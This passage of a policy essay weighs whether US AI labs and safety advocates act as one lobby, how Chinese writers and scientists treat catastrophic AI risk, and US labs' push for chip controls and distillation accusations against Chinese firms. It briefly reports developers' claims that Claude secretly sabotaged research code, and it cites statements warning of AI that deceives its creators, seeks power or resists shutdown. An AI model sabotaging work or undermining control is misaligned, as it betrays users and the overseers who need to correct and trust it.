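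The pause letter of March 2023 divided them further. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei did not sign it (scholars at Fudan University later brought up Amodei's absence). Tallinn did, although he had led an investment round in one of the companies being asked to pause. OpenAI had a selfish reason to support a pause, which would have kept competitors from overtaking GPT-4 for six months. Two months later, all three executives signed the statement on extinction risk, which did not commit them to any specific action.

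A signature commits the signer to little, so the 2024 fight over California's SB 1047 is better evidence. State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have regulated models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut down the copies they controlled, and hire independent auditors every year. The state's attorney general could have sued over violations that caused serious harm or posed an imminent threat. The bill did not require developers to get a licence. One of its sponsors was the sister organisation of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded.

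OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, even though it was the kind of law to expect if effective altruists and labs were working together to shut out competitors. It came from a group close to the effective-altruist movement and dealt with catastrophic risk, and opponents such as Ng and LeCun said it would hurt open-source developers. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill would drive talent out of California.

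| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | SB 1047, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman did not sign | Altman signed | Opposed |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis did not sign | Hassabis signed | Google opposed |
| Anthropic | Amodei did not sign | Amodei signed | Cautiously favourable after amendments |
| Meta | LeCun did not sign | LeCun did not sign | Opposed |
| Future of Life Institute | Organised it | Its president, Max Tegmark, signed | Supported |
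| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed | Supported |

OpenAI and Google took the same side as Meta on the two proposals that would have restricted them, even though Meta's chief scientist had accused them of scaremongering. A large company can profit from a rule that raises its rivals' costs, but the two companies evidently didn't think SB 1047 was such a rule, or they feared lawsuits more than they valued protection from newcomers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

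The labs' opposition to the bill could have been self-interested, like the lobbying for weak rules that worried Wei and colleagues' interviewees. But the labs would still have been lobbying against the advocates. The two could be a single lobby only if the labs fought the bill in public while hoping it would pass, and there is no sign of that.

Anthropic is the hard case for deciding whether labs and safety advocates are one lobby. In July 2024 it declined to support SB 1047 as written and asked for amendments that would, among other things, stop the state from enforcing the bill before any harm had occurred and drop a proposed new agency. Wiener accepted several of them. In August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain. The company could therefore claim to have helped a safety bill, though safety advocates could object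 that it had first got some of the enforcement provisions removed.

Many safety advocates accused Anthropic of trying to weaken protections for whistleblowers, and suspected that its objection to making cloud companies check their customers' identity served Amazon, one of its main investors. In 2025 they attacked it again over New York's RAISE Act. Clark, an Anthropic founder, had warned that the bill's fines might endanger smaller companies, which was the open-source side's favourite argument against safety bills. The advocates, who supposedly belong to the same lobby as Anthropic, called his claim false because the act covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on training.

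Neither camp is united, either. In 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly supported SB 1047, including people from companies that opposed it. According to Pirate Wires, more than 1,200 people at OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement in July 2026 that urged the White House to slow their employers down. Some effective altruists agree with Anthropic's managers, but many of the managers' critics also come from the movement.

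The evidence better supports describing labs and advocates as one network than as one lobby. People in both groups know one another, take money from some of the same donors and have similar fears, but they don't agree on binding laws. Their ties probably affect which risks policymakers in Washington hear about, and are a good reason for think tanks and fellows to disclose who pays them.

### Chinese accounts that keep them apart

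The Chinese podcast Silicon Valley 101 (硅谷101) came closest to this distinction in a conversation that TMTPost published as *AI安全背后的哲学思想，有效利他主义如何影响硅谷？* (2026) ("The philosophy behind AI safety: how does effective altruism influence Silicon Valley?"). One of its hosts, Hongjun (泓君), brought up an accusation then spreading online that METR, a non-profit that tests Anthropic's models, and other safety groups receive money from Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Moskovitz owns a large stake in Anthropic. This raised the question of how independent such tests could be.

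The guest, a technology journalist called Afra, dismissed this as a conspiracy theory. Afra thought the donors did have an agenda, to keep AI from getting out of control, but that it wasn't hidden. That dismissal is a little too quick, because an evaluator might hesitate to publish something that hurt a donor's shares even if the donor is sincere, and METR's readers can reasonably want to know who pays for its work.

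Afra then raised a better objection, asking whether a movement with so much money discovers which problems are important or helps to decide which ones are. A young researcher with a doctorate will find plenty of well-paid positions in AI safety and fewer elsewhere. Traditional think tanks in Washington struggle to hire AI analysts because the talented ones have gone to institutions that effective altruists fund. According to Afra, these institutions give researchers a good deal of freedom and don't ask them to change their beliefs. The effect on public debate could still be large, and unlike a secret agenda, an outsider could check it by counting jobs and grants.

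The accusation against METR had spread after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned the public about the labs' race toward superintelligence. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) presented the resignation as a media campaign by effective altruists. Even if it was, it is poor evidence for a network that works in Anthropic's interest, because the campaign embarrassed Anthropic two months before its stock-market listing and Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested.

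Another Chinese commentator takes the beliefs seriously but does not trust the company. In 虎嗅网's *禁止虐待Claude* (2026) ("No abusing Claude"), a writer for the WeChat account Dongcha Beating (动察Beating) describes Anthropic employees who plan to buy land in the countryside as a refuge, and a company that has apologised to its own model in case the model can suffer. People who had invented the danger to sell software would be unlikely to do these things. The writer sees a sharp conflict between the company's effective-altruist faith and its business. The same WeChat account returned to this conflict in November. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026) reports that Anthropic had dropped a firm promise not to train potentially catastrophic models, and that Karnofsky, the movement's best-known recruit to the company, acknowledged pushing for the change. Anthropic's critics among the advocates had feared this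 would happen.

### Chinese accounts that merge them

Other writers treat the movement and the company as the same thing. Six days after the essay on the dropped promise, Dongcha Beating published a much angrier one, 虎嗅网's *Claude现在是赛博田柯宇* (2026), about developers who accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their research code. It changes one character to turn effective altruism (有效利他) into "effective exclusion" (有效排他), and connects the movement to Anthropic's limits on what researchers can do with its models and to its campaign for regulation. Anthropic had admitted interfering invisibly with some research on advanced AI before it withdrew the measure. The interference is a fair reason to distrust Anthropic, but it is little reason to distrust advocates who had no part in the decision, and the pun blames them too.

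The WeChat account Xinzhi Guanchasuo (心智观察所) goes much further in 虎嗅网's *了不起的盖茨比* (2026) ("The Great Gatsby"), the third part of a series on Anthropic's origins. The article follows Karnofsky from the hedge fund Bridgewater to GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded in 2007, and then to Open Philanthropy and a house he shared with the Amodeis. Much of this is useful history that business reporters tend to skip. But the writer also calls the whole network a cult and compares it to an occult racist order in Vienna before the First World War. The evidence for this is communal living, a private vocabulary and a belief in one's own mission, but plenty of harmless groups have all three.

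The essay places Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei in one movement, which doesn't fit the facts it reports. It fairly describes how, in 2012, Karnofsky published a long criticism of Yudkowsky's institute to explain why GiveWell would not recommend it, and thanked Amodei for comments on the draft. Yudkowsky has since called for an international ban on advanced AI, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres that break it. He and Amodei may have had friends and a donor in common, but it makes no sense to read Yudkowsky's warnings as advertising for Amodei's company, Anthropic, which could not exist under such a ban.

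Western critics and American officials also treat labs and advocates as one lobby. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and the movement a dangerous cult. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, dismissed the advocacy group Humans First as a shadowy effective-altruist campaign, according to *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, a complaint by a member of the group who is openly both an effective altruist and a conservative. Chinese writers could have found this confusion in Western sources, but similar wording doesn't show that either side borrowed from the other.

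Yuyuan Tantian does not distinguish labs from advocates, because it leaves the advocates out. The only Americans in its account who want limits on AI models are Anthropic and a government that gives way to the companies, so any safety rule appears to be a company's rule. It interprets Anthropic's lobbying, its $40 million donation and its share sale as ways of buying the power to define (定义权) which models count as dangerous. This makes it easy to conclude that American proposals for controlling advanced models would impose an order that American companies helped to define.

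The omission also deprives Yuyuan Tantian of some support for its own demands. It wants the United States to investigate American AI companies and make them accept third-party audits before asking China to restrict anything. SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits of the largest developers. American safety advocates campaigned for the bill, and OpenAI, Google and Meta campaigned against it.

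## Chinese signatories and sympathetic coverage, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, some of China's most senior computer scientists have signed warnings that AI could end in catastrophe, as American labs and advocates have also warned, and have helped to draft several of them. Chinese outlets have also summarised Western essays on the danger at length. These scientists could be mistaken, but they have little reason to serve American dominance, so anyone who says that catastrophic risk is an American invention has to explain why they take it seriously.

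### Who signed what

Zeng Yi signed the pause letter in March 2023 and the one-sentence extinction statement that May. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) reported two other Chinese signatories, but the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists at least one more, Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute.

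In October 2023 the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Zhang is a former president of Baidu who now teaches at Tsinghua University. The non-profit Safe AI Forum organises the meetings, and each of the five so far has ended with a joint statement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements.

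The Future of Life Institute launched the statement on superintelligence on October 22, 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

The table covers people who work at institutions in mainland China and leaves out Chinese researchers abroad.

| Statement | What it says | Signatories in mainland China |
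|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", like the risks of pandemics and nuclear war | Zhang Yaqin, Zeng Yi, Zhan Xianyuan, Zhang Jianyi |
| IDAIS Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action is critical to stop uncontrolled frontier AI from "posing unacceptable risks to humanity" | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang |
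| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | Nobody should develop AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or enable cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Zhang Peng, Li Hang, Tian Tian, Tian Suning |
| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | States should treat AI safety as "a global public good" and prepare for emergencies together | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Tang Jie, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao |
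| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | Some AI systems already show a "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts" | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Gao Qiqi, Pan Xudong, Xu Wei, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Fu Jie, Wei Kai, Hu Naying, Zhu Yibo, Tian Tian, Brian Tse |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan, probably Zhang Peng |
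| IDAIS London, April 2026 | States should recognise the common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and work to prevent them | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and others |

IDAIS omits Zhang Yaqin from its Venice list but places him at the meeting in its account, and *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page by the research group FAR.AI, lists him as a signatory. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Zhang Yaqin as signatories of the superintelligence statement, and Zeng later said that he and Xue had signed it. The "Peng Zhang" whom the Future of Life Institute lists among AI company executives is probably the chief executive of the Chinese model developer Zhipu.

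### What the signatories stood to gain

Most of these signatories are academics with no frontier lab to protect. But Zhang Peng runs Zhipu, Tang Jie is its chief scientist, Li Hang signed as head of research at ByteDance, and Zhu Yibo co-founded the model developer StepFun. If safety proposals were a plan to shut out the American labs' rivals, these four would be among those shut out. Their signatures suggest that they did not see the proposals that way, though signing required as little of them as it did of Altman.

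Besides signing, Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of technology policy, helped write a paper on managing extreme AI risks that the journal *Science* published in May 2024. Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024) introduced a full Chinese translation of the paper.

A suspicious reader can still find commercial interests among the signatories. Tian Tian, who signed the Beijing and Shanghai statements, heads the safety company RealAI, which gains customers when people worry about AI. Sam Bowman, who signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, is a researcher at Anthropic. But Bowman was one of more than 30 signatories each time, and Anthropic would also have to comply with the measures proposed in the Shanghai statement, which calls for mandatory safety evaluations of developers and an international body to help verify that nobody crosses agreed red lines.

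The London statement bears directly on the dispute over open-weight models. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces it in Chinese and English. The statement predicts that, within a year, people with minimal resources will be able to carry out some cyberattacks that once required a state. It therefore asks governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability. Developers would have to test any model above the threshold before release and delay the release if necessary, under a legal compact, not just a voluntary promise. The statement describes such delays as particularly important for open-weight models.

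Western open-source advocates would probably call this rule a moat. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, so much of the extra burden would fall on them. Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed anyway, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Their support does not show that the rule is good, but it gives little reason to think the rule is a scheme to keep China behind.

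The London statement also partly addresses the worry that American companies will define which models count as dangerous. It calls for leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models for cyber and biological dangers, so that developers do not make the important judgements alone. Beijing could then compare its own results with Anthropic's or Washington's, but a country that couldn't afford such testing would still depend on someone else's judgement.

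Several signatories have political interests too. Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, hold senior positions in the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its leaders credibly claim government support, though the exact relationship is unclear. Warnings from such people help China look like a responsible power, which is a reason to discount those warnings a little.

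The Chinese government itself now talks about the risk of losing control of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping, who told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that countries must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". A Chinese commentator who calls loss of control an American scare story is therefore contradicting Xi. MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, collected only encouraging statements, so its list is a poor guide to what China would agree to.

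### Zeng Yi and Xue Lan on the companies

Zeng and Xue distrust AI companies too, but mostly for building too fast and promising too much. In May 2023 Zeng told the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao why he had signed the pause letter. He said companies were all rushing into large models and few talked about how to prevent the risks. He doubted that a six-month pause would be long enough. He also insisted that current AI only looks intelligent and understands nothing.

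That last point is hard to reconcile with LeiTech's theory that safety warnings are advertisements, since Zeng tells people that the product is less intelligent than it seems. The superintelligent systems he fears do not exist yet.

The newspaper treated the letter sympathetically but softened it. It repeated the letter's question about whether to risk losing control of civilisation, then said the signatories were really worried that AI would empty human life of meaning, not that it would overtake human intelligence. The letter raised both worries. The newspaper also mentioned that LeCun opposed the pause, without giving his reasons. Liang Zheng, a governance scholar at Tsinghua, thought people needn't worry too much, since humanity had handled many risky technologies before. He disagreed with Zeng about the risk but did not criticise the decision to sign.

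On April 29, 2026, Zeng and Xue joined a discussion on existential risk that the American senator Bernie Sanders had organised in Washington. The transcript is in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Sanders asked whether Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Zeng did not endorse the figure, but he agreed about the danger and said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough, and no practical method for doing so. He accused companies of wanting people to believe that current AI really understands them, and warned that this mistaken belief could lead to catastrophe.

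To address suspicion about motives, Zeng proposed relying on independent scientists, who should speak "from the perspective of science, not from the perspective of benefit". This is sensible but incomplete, because Zeng himself heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which matters more when people think AI is dangerous. Ng had complained about the same incentive at Western non-profits.

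Xue used the discussion to reject the idea that the United States and China are in an AI race. In Tsinghua University's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), he uses the word "frightening" for a world in which a few countries and companies hold the most powerful tools. Writers who make the hegemony argument share that fear, but Xue concludes that the two countries should develop safety standards and emergency protocols together, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe".

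Both men have also made their case in the party's main newspaper. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried excerpts from Zeng's interview with a People's Daily commentator, with a note that the views were not necessarily China Daily's. The Macau Post Daily reprinted the excerpts. Zeng argued it was better to slow down and lay a foundation for safety than to seek quick success, and said countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development. That duty would apply to China as well as the United States.

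In a July interview with People's Daily, translated by Pekingnology (2026), Xue distinguished three kinds of risk and said loss of control worried him most. He wanted to avoid a stage at which AI improves itself without human engineers, and noted that more people in the industry were asking whether it was time to pause. Asked why Europeans and Americans were more anxious about AI, he pointed to their memory of painful industrial revolutions, whereas China had received those technologies once they were mature. He did not mention lobbying or marketing.

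But Xue also said that society could not accept being pushed along by the companies developing large models, and that these companies should not keep all the wealth AI creates. He praised China's leadership at length and saw little reason to expect more from Washington at present. In the interview, he supports taking catastrophic risk seriously, controlling the companies and giving China a larger say, and he seems to see no tension among these aims.

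American critics attacked the Sanders event because of its Chinese guests. The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Proponents of the hegemony argument accuse Americans of holding a similar view. According to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down together. It is unclear how much criticism Zeng and Xue have faced in China for signing Western statements.

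### Sixty-one sources on four essays

The AI Frontiers analysis of May 2026 is the best available account of how such warnings reach ordinary Chinese readers. The analysis, by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws on 61 mainland sources that discussed four Western essays. These were Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology"; "AI 2027"; Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which argues for an American AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project; and "Superintelligence Strategy", which proposes that states deter one another from building superintelligence.

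| Essay | Chinese sources | Share mentioning US-China competition | Estimated readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | 13 | Not given | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | 6 | Not given | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027" | More than 20 | 60% | More than 1 million |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" | More than 20 | 18% | More than 1 million |

Of the 61 sources, about 52 (85 percent) took no position on the essay they described. AI Frontiers calls the pattern "serious, sympathetic engagement", which is a little generous given that most sources took no side. The analysis does not report how many of the other nine or so were favourable. One user of the question-and-answer site Zhihu (知乎) was clearly favourable, comparing humanity to passengers discussing dinner while the front of their car is already over a cliff.

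Only 43 percent of the sources, about 26, mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four essays. Wallstreetcn's omission of the paragraph on the Communist Party was one of several changes to material about China. A headhunting firm's translation of Amodei's essay replaced the party with "large state entities". AI Era published a timeline of "AI 2027" that left out every event involving China.

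These cuts removed the passages that would best support the hegemony argument. The summaries presented Amodei as a worried expert, and most readers never learned from them that he considers their government a threat. The omission probably made his warnings easier to accept, but a reader who later discovers his politics could decide that the whole essay was a pretext.

View counts are only a rough measure of readership because one person can account for several views. Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. On Zhihu, discussions of Amodei's essay reached nearly 280,000 views and those of "AI 2027" nearly 200,000.

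The other results need caution too. AI Frontiers does not explain how the author searched for sources or decided what counted as neutral, and as far as it reports, one person did all the coding. A second coder might have classified some of the articles differently. The four essays are all long, dramatic predictions of superintelligence, so their reception can't show how the same outlets would treat a company's lobbying or a licensing bill. The evidence also ends in early 2026, before Chinese commentators turned to Anthropic's campaign for regulation that summer.

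### Both views at Fudan

On March 10, 2026, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai held a workshop with the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, and a research centre at Tongji University. According to Fudan University's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026), nearly 20 experts took part. Emmie Hine of the Safe AI Forum recommended ways for China to regulate frontier AI, and others discussed how the two countries could verify each other's compliance with an agreement. Gao Qiqi, a fellow of the Fudan centre who had signed the Shanghai statement, asked all countries to take the risks of artificial general intelligence seriously. Three months later, the Fudan centre published analyses that applied the idea of regulatory capture to Anthropic.

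The centre could have held the same view throughout. A company that makes fire doors might lobby for a building code that only its own doors satisfy, but fire would still be a real danger. Someone who accepted both points would treat this as weak capture, and would keep the requirement for fire doors but rewrite the specification so that other manufacturers could meet it.

Authors at the same university centre may also disagree. Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan, takes the danger from superintelligence seriously. Yang (2025) proposes in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* that a superintelligence should treat human beings as ends, and so obey an order to shut down without arguing or copying itself to survive.

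Yang also distrusts the companies. In the centre's report *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"), Yang and colleagues (2026) describe superintelligence as turning from a technological fantasy into a real problem. They compare the superintelligence that multinational technology companies control to a Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful sovereign, and warn that people are giving up their judgement for efficiency. They fear that living with such systems would change what it means to be human even if nobody died, and that the kinds of tests and risk levels the labs use would miss this.

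## 2025 and 2026: US labs' requests for chip controls and limits on Chinese models

The licences that Altman proposed in 2023 would have applied to any developer above a threshold, whatever its nationality. After DeepSeek's R1 model matched the best American ones in January 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic began asking Washington for measures aimed at China. Chinese writers could now quote the labs themselves as well as their critics. The labs wanted to ban different things at different times, though journalists in both countries often summarise their requests, sometimes fairly, as a call for a "ban".

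### Amodei on chips

About a week after R1's release, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the model's success made American limits on chip sales to China more important. He asked for "well-enforced export controls" and wrote that the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that China could still legally buy, "should be banned". He did not ask for any restriction on Chinese models. He wrote that he didn't see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, and took no position on reports that they had trained on the outputs of Western models.

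He argued that developers find cheaper ways to train a model of given quality every year (he guessed that the cost falls about fourfold) but spend the savings on better models, so their budgets keep growing. DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, was close to American models seven to ten months older, which he considered roughly on trend. He expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. He argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of chips but probably not $100 billion. If the controls held, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, and since AI can help build better AI, they "might take a commanding and long-lasting lead on the global stage".

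That sentence is better evidence for the hegemony argument than anything Altman told the Senate. Amodei added in a footnote that he wanted to prevent China from gaining military dominance, not to deny it the benefits of AI in science and medicine, but the lead he hoped for extends well beyond defence.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) took the opposite view that week. It argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to use scarce chips more efficiently, while costing American companies sales. Amodei thought scarcity had little to do with that progress. He cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips worth about $1 billion, within a factor of two or three of what the major American labs had.

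Chip controls cost Anthropic nothing directly, because it buys chips and Nvidia is the one that loses sales. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, the controls are an unusually attractive way to raise a rival's costs, since another company pays for them. Anthropic therefore has a possible motive to argue for the controls, and Nvidia has one to argue against them.

### OpenAI's submission and a Beijing editorial

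On March 13, 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. Lehane (2025), who signed them as the company's vice president for global affairs, described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and warned against building critical infrastructure on its models. Lehane did not propose a ban on DeepSeek in governments, the military or intelligence services, although TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* reported that the company wanted one.

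Lehane did propose other bans. He wanted American diplomats to "coordinate global bans on CCP-aligned AI infrastructure, including Huawei chips" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). He said security rules for data centres in trusted countries "could include" a ban on Chinese-made equipment and "models that violate user privacy and create security risks". It is unclear whether this means all Chinese models or only those with these faults. He also wanted to keep China in a category of countries "prohibited from accessing democratic AI systems", which would restrict what China can use rather than what it can sell.

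The rest of the submission is mostly about weakening rules at home. Lehane complained of 781 AI bills in American states and asked that companies cooperating voluntarily with the federal government be protected from laws like SB 1047. He also wanted American developers to remain free to train on copyrighted work. If Chinese companies had unlimited data and American ones didn't, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Critics had accused OpenAI in 2023 of wanting strict rules that small companies couldn't afford, but by 2025 it wanted light rules for American companies of every size and restrictions on Chinese ones.

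In 2025, editors at the Beijing Cultural Review (文化纵横) published an editorial accusing right-wing Silicon Valley investors, such as Peter Thiel, of playing up rivalry with China to obtain export controls abroad and deregulation at home. The translator Jeffrey Ding describes the journal as influential among Chinese liberal intellectuals. Lu's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* introduces and summarises the editorial. The editors ended with OpenAI's submission, saying the company had lobbied for "democratic AI" and for a ban on China's "authoritarian AI". Both labels are close to Lehane's own words, but his proposals were narrower than the ban they described.

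The editorial blames different people than later Chinese criticism does. It faults "accelerationists" who rush out new technology with little regard for human welfare, which is similar to what Zeng Yi says about AI companies. It does not describe AI safety as a pretext. The editors' explanation doesn't fit Amodei, who had made the most detailed case for chip controls but is one of the executives who warn most about catastrophe.

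They also cite DeepSeek as proof that innovation doesn't require large amounts of capital. If Amodei's figure of $1 billion in chips is even roughly right, DeepSeek is a poor example. Ding found some of the editorial's comparisons too crude.

### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

In September 2025 Anthropic banned some of its own customers. It already refused to serve companies in China, and *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended this to companies anywhere that are more than 50 percent owned by firms based in China or another unsupported country. Anthropic justified the change on security grounds, saying that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services. It also gave a competitive reason, that the companies could distil its models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" in America and allied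 countries. It repeated its request to government for "strong export controls".

CGTN (2025), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, reported the change neutrally and gave Anthropic's national security reasons. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the company wanted to keep its technology from China's military and intelligence services, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

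TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible loss of revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $9 billion at the end of that year, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that a Chinese critic of the company later cited. A loss of $300 million, for example, would have been about 3 percent of that revenue, or about 0.5 percent by the summer of 2026, when annualised revenue had passed $60 billion.

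Giving up a few percent of revenue is some evidence that Anthropic means what it says about security, since a company interested only in this year's sales would have kept the customers. But Anthropic's own competitive reason weakens that evidence, because keeping its best product away from future rivals could also be good business.

### The distillation accusations

Amodei had expected that many companies would be able to build a good reasoning model only for a short time. Chinese developers kept up, however, and in February 2026 Anthropic offered a new explanation for their progress. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training data from Claude. Anthropic said it had identified the companies through IP addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, information from industry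 partners.

On June 10 it wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accusing Alibaba of doing the same through almost 25,000 accounts. A Reuters report carried by Euronext (2026) made the letter public two weeks later. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave the longest list, naming seven Chinese companies.

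| Accusation | Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | Over 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
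| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| September 2026 | SenseTime, MiniMax | Not given | Not given |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges. The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so its totals can't be added together.

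In February Anthropic asked for "rapid, coordinated action among industry players, policymakers, and the global AI community". In June its head of policy, Sarah Heck, urged Congress to respond with "export controls on advanced American compute" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*). The September chapter on distillation describes Anthropic's own defences and does not propose a law. Anthropic did not ask for a ban on Chinese models in any of these public statements. The labs may ask for more in private. The Chinese columnist She Zongming (佘宗明) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were lobbying behind closed doors for limits on Chinese open models, though Amodei said in July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

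Chip controls are an odd way to stop the use of fake accounts. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told Osmonbekov that querying a model over the internet "is not exporting the model", so existing controls don't apply. Congress could change that by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to some uses of American technology through the cloud. Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale also needs advanced chips, so restricting chips would limit it. But it also complains that distillation gives its rivals powerful models for a fraction of the usual cost, and a chip shortage will do less to hold back a cheaper method.

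Anthropic's case for chip controls has also become hard to refute. In January 2025 Amodei credited DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations" and concluded that the controls mattered more than ever. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed Chinese progress "in significant part" to extraction from American models, and concluded that this reinforced the case for controls. The two explanations are compatible, since a company can both innovate and copy, but if either one supports controls, Chinese progress can never be evidence against them.

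### How far distillation helped

The counts measure how much the accused companies used Claude, not how much they learned from it. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers, almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. Moonshot kept at least some of the answers for training. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal systems. Both practices broke Anthropic's rules, but neither is the same as training a model on millions of copied answers.

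Anthropic says it found in its own research that distillation brings "significant uplift" in areas such as coding and reasoning, with fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected, but it gave no figures. A direct test would compare the same model trained with and without Claude's outputs. Only the Chinese companies could run that test on their own models, but Anthropic could publish the details of its experiments.

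The benefit probably also varied by company. In February, DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. If that is all it took in that campaign, distillation from Claude can hardly explain most of its progress up to then. Distillation is a more plausible explanation for MiniMax, which accounted for 13 million exchanges. Anthropic says MiniMax was still training a model at the time and redirected nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of that version's release.

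### Denials and the charge of hegemony

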